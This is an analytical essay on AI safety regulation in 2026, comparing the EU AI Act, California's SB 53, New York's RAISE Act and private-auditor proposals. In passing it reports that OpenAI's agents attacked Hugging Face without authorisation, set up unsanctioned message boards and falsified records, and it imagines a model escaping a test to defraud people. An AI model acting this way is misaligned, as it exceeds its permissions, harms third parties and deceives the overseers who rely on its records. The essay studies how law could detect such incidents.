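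On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding".

Some lawmakers had also asked for a voluntary agreement, but because they thought AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that the lawmakers who wrote the California, New York and Illinois AI safety laws wanted companies to negotiate a shared limit on the pace of development, with independent verification. They did not see the agreement as a substitute for legislation.

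### The laws as they stand

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Their developers must test the models and protect them against theft, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. Developers can comply by following a code of practice, which lists four dangers: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers who follow the code are also expected to search for other dangers.

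California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, report certain incidents and protect whistleblowers. They must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* describes the law as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into something the public can monitor and enforce. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach.

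| Law | Which developers it covers | When it took or takes effect | Deadline for reporting incidents | Maximum penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, rules on systemic risk | Presumed to apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | Without undue delay | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties for companies with revenue above $500 million | January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
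| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of the most advanced models | January 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |

Illinois went further on inspection. Its SB 315, passed in 2026, was the first US law to require outside safety auditors, according to KTVU. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let private organisations certify AI developers, who could then use the certificate as a defence in some lawsuits.

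The penalties in California and New York are small for companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that SB 53 counts as large, and a far smaller share for the leading ones. Companies are more likely to comply with these laws to avoid bad publicity or keep their customers than to avoid the fines. The EU's maximum fine, by contrast, could reach $600 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue.

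People disagree about how far California can check what companies tell it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state commissioned, recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, write that SB 53 follows this approach by letting companies design their own safeguards while government bodies check their claims. ARI, an advocacy group that favours stronger rules, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has "no systematic way to verify compliance", so the state would have to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

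ARI's objection is convincing for unforeseen dangers. A whistleblower or journalist can reveal that a company broke its own rules, but is unlikely to notice a danger that the company's specialists missed. Singer and colleagues themselves say that California needs better ways to evaluate AI systems, fuller information about serious incidents and a response to recursive self-improvement.

### Which rules need an explanation

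The AI Act's right to explanation is the clearest legal requirement to explain decisions made with AI. A person can ask for the main reasons behind a decision that significantly affects them, such as a refused loan, if it relied on certain high-risk AI systems. This protects individuals from unfair treatment, but it applies only after somebody has made a decision about a particular person, so it would not have helped anyone anticipate the attack on Hugging Face. The *National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that the EU had also postponed the main duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest.

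The laws on catastrophic risk require a different kind of explanation. Under SB 53, a developer must explain its safety procedures but not how its model works. Incident reports, audits, limits on access and strict liability can all apply to a system that nobody understands. NIST's framework recommends that organisations explain their models, but it is voluntary.

Lawmakers had good reason not to require explanations that researchers cannot yet produce, but the omission leaves a gap for self-improving AI. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, Ball notes that no one is required to explain or test AI systems that other AI systems have engineered. A law could fill part of this gap without demanding a complete explanation, by requiring developers to register predictions about each new model's behaviour and publish how accurate those predictions were.

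### Two events and the duties that applied

Two events in 2026 show how such duties work in practice. OpenAI's agents carried out an attack in July, and research at Anthropic accelerated more than the company's published figures showed. The entries below on audits and stopping conditions are hypothetical.

| Duty | The agents' attack | The acceleration of research |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incident report under SB 53 | Not required, according to the state | Not required, since faster research is not an incident |
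| SB 53 summaries on internal use | Could have mentioned the warnings of May and June, if OpenAI had considered them a catastrophic risk | Could have mentioned the acceleration, if Anthropic had recognised it and considered it a catastrophic risk |
| Incident report under the EU AI Act | Required only if the harm was serious enough and the Act covered the models involved | Not required |
| Report under the RAISE Act | Not in force | Not in force |
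| Outside audit | Could have found the message boards, if it took place between May and July | Could have compared public claims with internal data, as METR did voluntarily |
| Stopping condition | Could have ended the test on 27 June | Could have triggered a pause once progress passed a set speed, but only after somebody measured it |
| Liability | Could have made OpenAI pay Hugging Face afterwards | No effect, because there was no victim to sue |
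| Disclosure to investors | No known role | Produced a warning on 2 November, when the acceleration was well under way |

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold. Most of the law's definitions of an incident require death, injury or an actual catastrophe, and a catastrophe means more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion of damage. One definition has no such requirement. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Someone could have argued that this definition applied, because some of the agents falsified records and OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception.

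An earlier California bill, SB 1047, might have settled the question. Its definition of an incident included any case in which a model acted on its own, without a user's request, in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. Pho reports that Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, thinks it was a mistake to choose the narrower SB 53. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that SB 53 lost safety and liability provisions after the industry lobbied against them.

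A broader definition would have helped only if the reports arrived in time. If the law had covered the unauthorised message board that triggered the alert on 27 June, California's 15-day deadline would have allowed OpenAI to wait until 12 July, the second day of the attack, to report it. New York's 72-hour deadline would have required a report by 30 June, 11 days before the attack began. Officials would then have had to recognise the message board's importance faster than OpenAI's own managers did. They might have done so if they had also received a report about the similar events in May.

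OpenAI itself asked for stricter rules afterwards. In August, it wanted SB 53 amended "to expand safeguards", including the monitoring of models during training and evaluation (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The amendment would have addressed the right stage of development, but it would not have covered the acceleration at Anthropic, which involved no misbehaviour by a model.

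The public warning about the acceleration appeared in a share-sale filing, because companies that sell shares have to tell investors about important risks. Securities law does not list specific AI dangers, so it can cover ones that lawmakers never considered. But it protects investors rather than the public, and it requires much less of companies that stay private. An AI law could similarly require developers to report any material change in how fast they are improving their models, whatever the cause.

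### The case against regulation

Critics say that rules lag behind the technology. Training thresholds are a good example, and Kolt complains that the EU's procedure for updating its list of high-risk uses is cumbersome. This is a strong argument against detailed technical requirements, but a weaker one against a duty to report incidents, which still makes sense when the systems change, provided "incident" is defined broadly enough.

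The cost of compliance may also burden small developers most. A safety team of ten people costs about the same at a company with $50 million in revenue as at one with $50 billion. SB 53 reduces this problem by reserving its heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. But a small company exempt from those duties can also build a dangerous system, especially as training becomes cheaper.

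Large companies might welcome regulation because it keeps competitors out. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) covers a request that invites this suspicion. Ball argues that in recent decades technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to protect themselves from competition. He worries more that lawyers, doctors and teachers could press a powerful AI regulator to protect their jobs, for example by requiring a licensed professional to review everything an AI system produces. Lawmakers can reduce both dangers by giving the regulator a narrow task, such as preventing catastrophes.

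Another objection is that laws against unforeseen harms are speculative. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 for building rules around "demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical harms". It argues for disclosure and incident reports over technical requirements or approval before release, partly because experts do not yet agree on standards for dangerous behaviour. This is a reasonable way to learn from small failures, but it gives no protection if the first demonstrated harm is catastrophic.

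Singer and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma", since early rules may be bad and late rules may be useless. They propose starting with duties that produce evidence. The July attack shows that this approach is weak when the duties are too narrow. The attack was important evidence about autonomous AI, but by the state's own account, the law did not require a report of it.

### Private governance and the federal government

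Ball proposes replacing much of the regulator's work with competition. A government commission would license several private organisations to set safety standards and audit AI companies each year. Companies could choose whether to join and which organisation to use. If customers misused a certified company's models, the company could not be sued under tort law, which covers wrongful injury and damage. It would lose this protection if it behaved recklessly or deceitfully.

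He compares AI to electricity and telephones, whose suppliers are not generally liable for what criminals do with them. He also imagines someone who finds a spring whose water gives apes human intelligence, and argues that making her liable for everything anyone later does with intelligence would soon close the spring. He adds that courts are an expensive way to compensate victims, who receive only about half the money paid out in such lawsuits.

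Competing auditors might attract customers by being lenient. To deter this, Ball proposes that if the commission found an auditor negligent, it could revoke the auditor's licence, and every company that used the auditor would lose its protection. Companies would therefore have a reason to avoid careless auditors. But the penalty is so severe that officials might hesitate to use it, particularly if most of the industry had chosen the same auditor. They would also probably learn of the negligence only after serious harm.

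The proposal suits unforeseen dangers because private auditors could change their standards faster than a legislature can change a law, and because several organisations with different methods are less likely to all miss the same danger. The proposal also keeps companies liable for harm from their own use of their models. More than a year before July 2026, Ball gave the example of an OpenAI model that escapes from a test and defrauds strangers, and wrote that OpenAI should probably be liable. The proposal's main weakness is that joining is voluntary. A company that thought it faced little risk of lawsuits could stay out, and it might be the one that most needed an audit. Ball now works at OpenAI, according to Singer and colleagues, whose report he advised on.

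The Trump administration has opposed strict regulation, especially by states. In December 2025 the president ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He argued that 50 different sets of rules would slow American companies in their competition with China. The Associated Press reported that he vowed never to "stifle" AI when he announced the accord in September 2026.

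A single national standard would be simpler for companies, and AI risks cross state borders. But challenging state laws does not create a national one, and if the challenges succeed, companies will have fewer binding duties until a national law is passed. Conflicting rules are also a smaller problem than they would be if all 50 states had very different laws, because the three state laws are similar. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

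The accord says that companies need internal controls and an outside auditor, so the administration disagrees with the states mostly about enforcement. If a company signed the accord and then dismissed its auditor to release a model sooner, nobody could take it to court under the accord.
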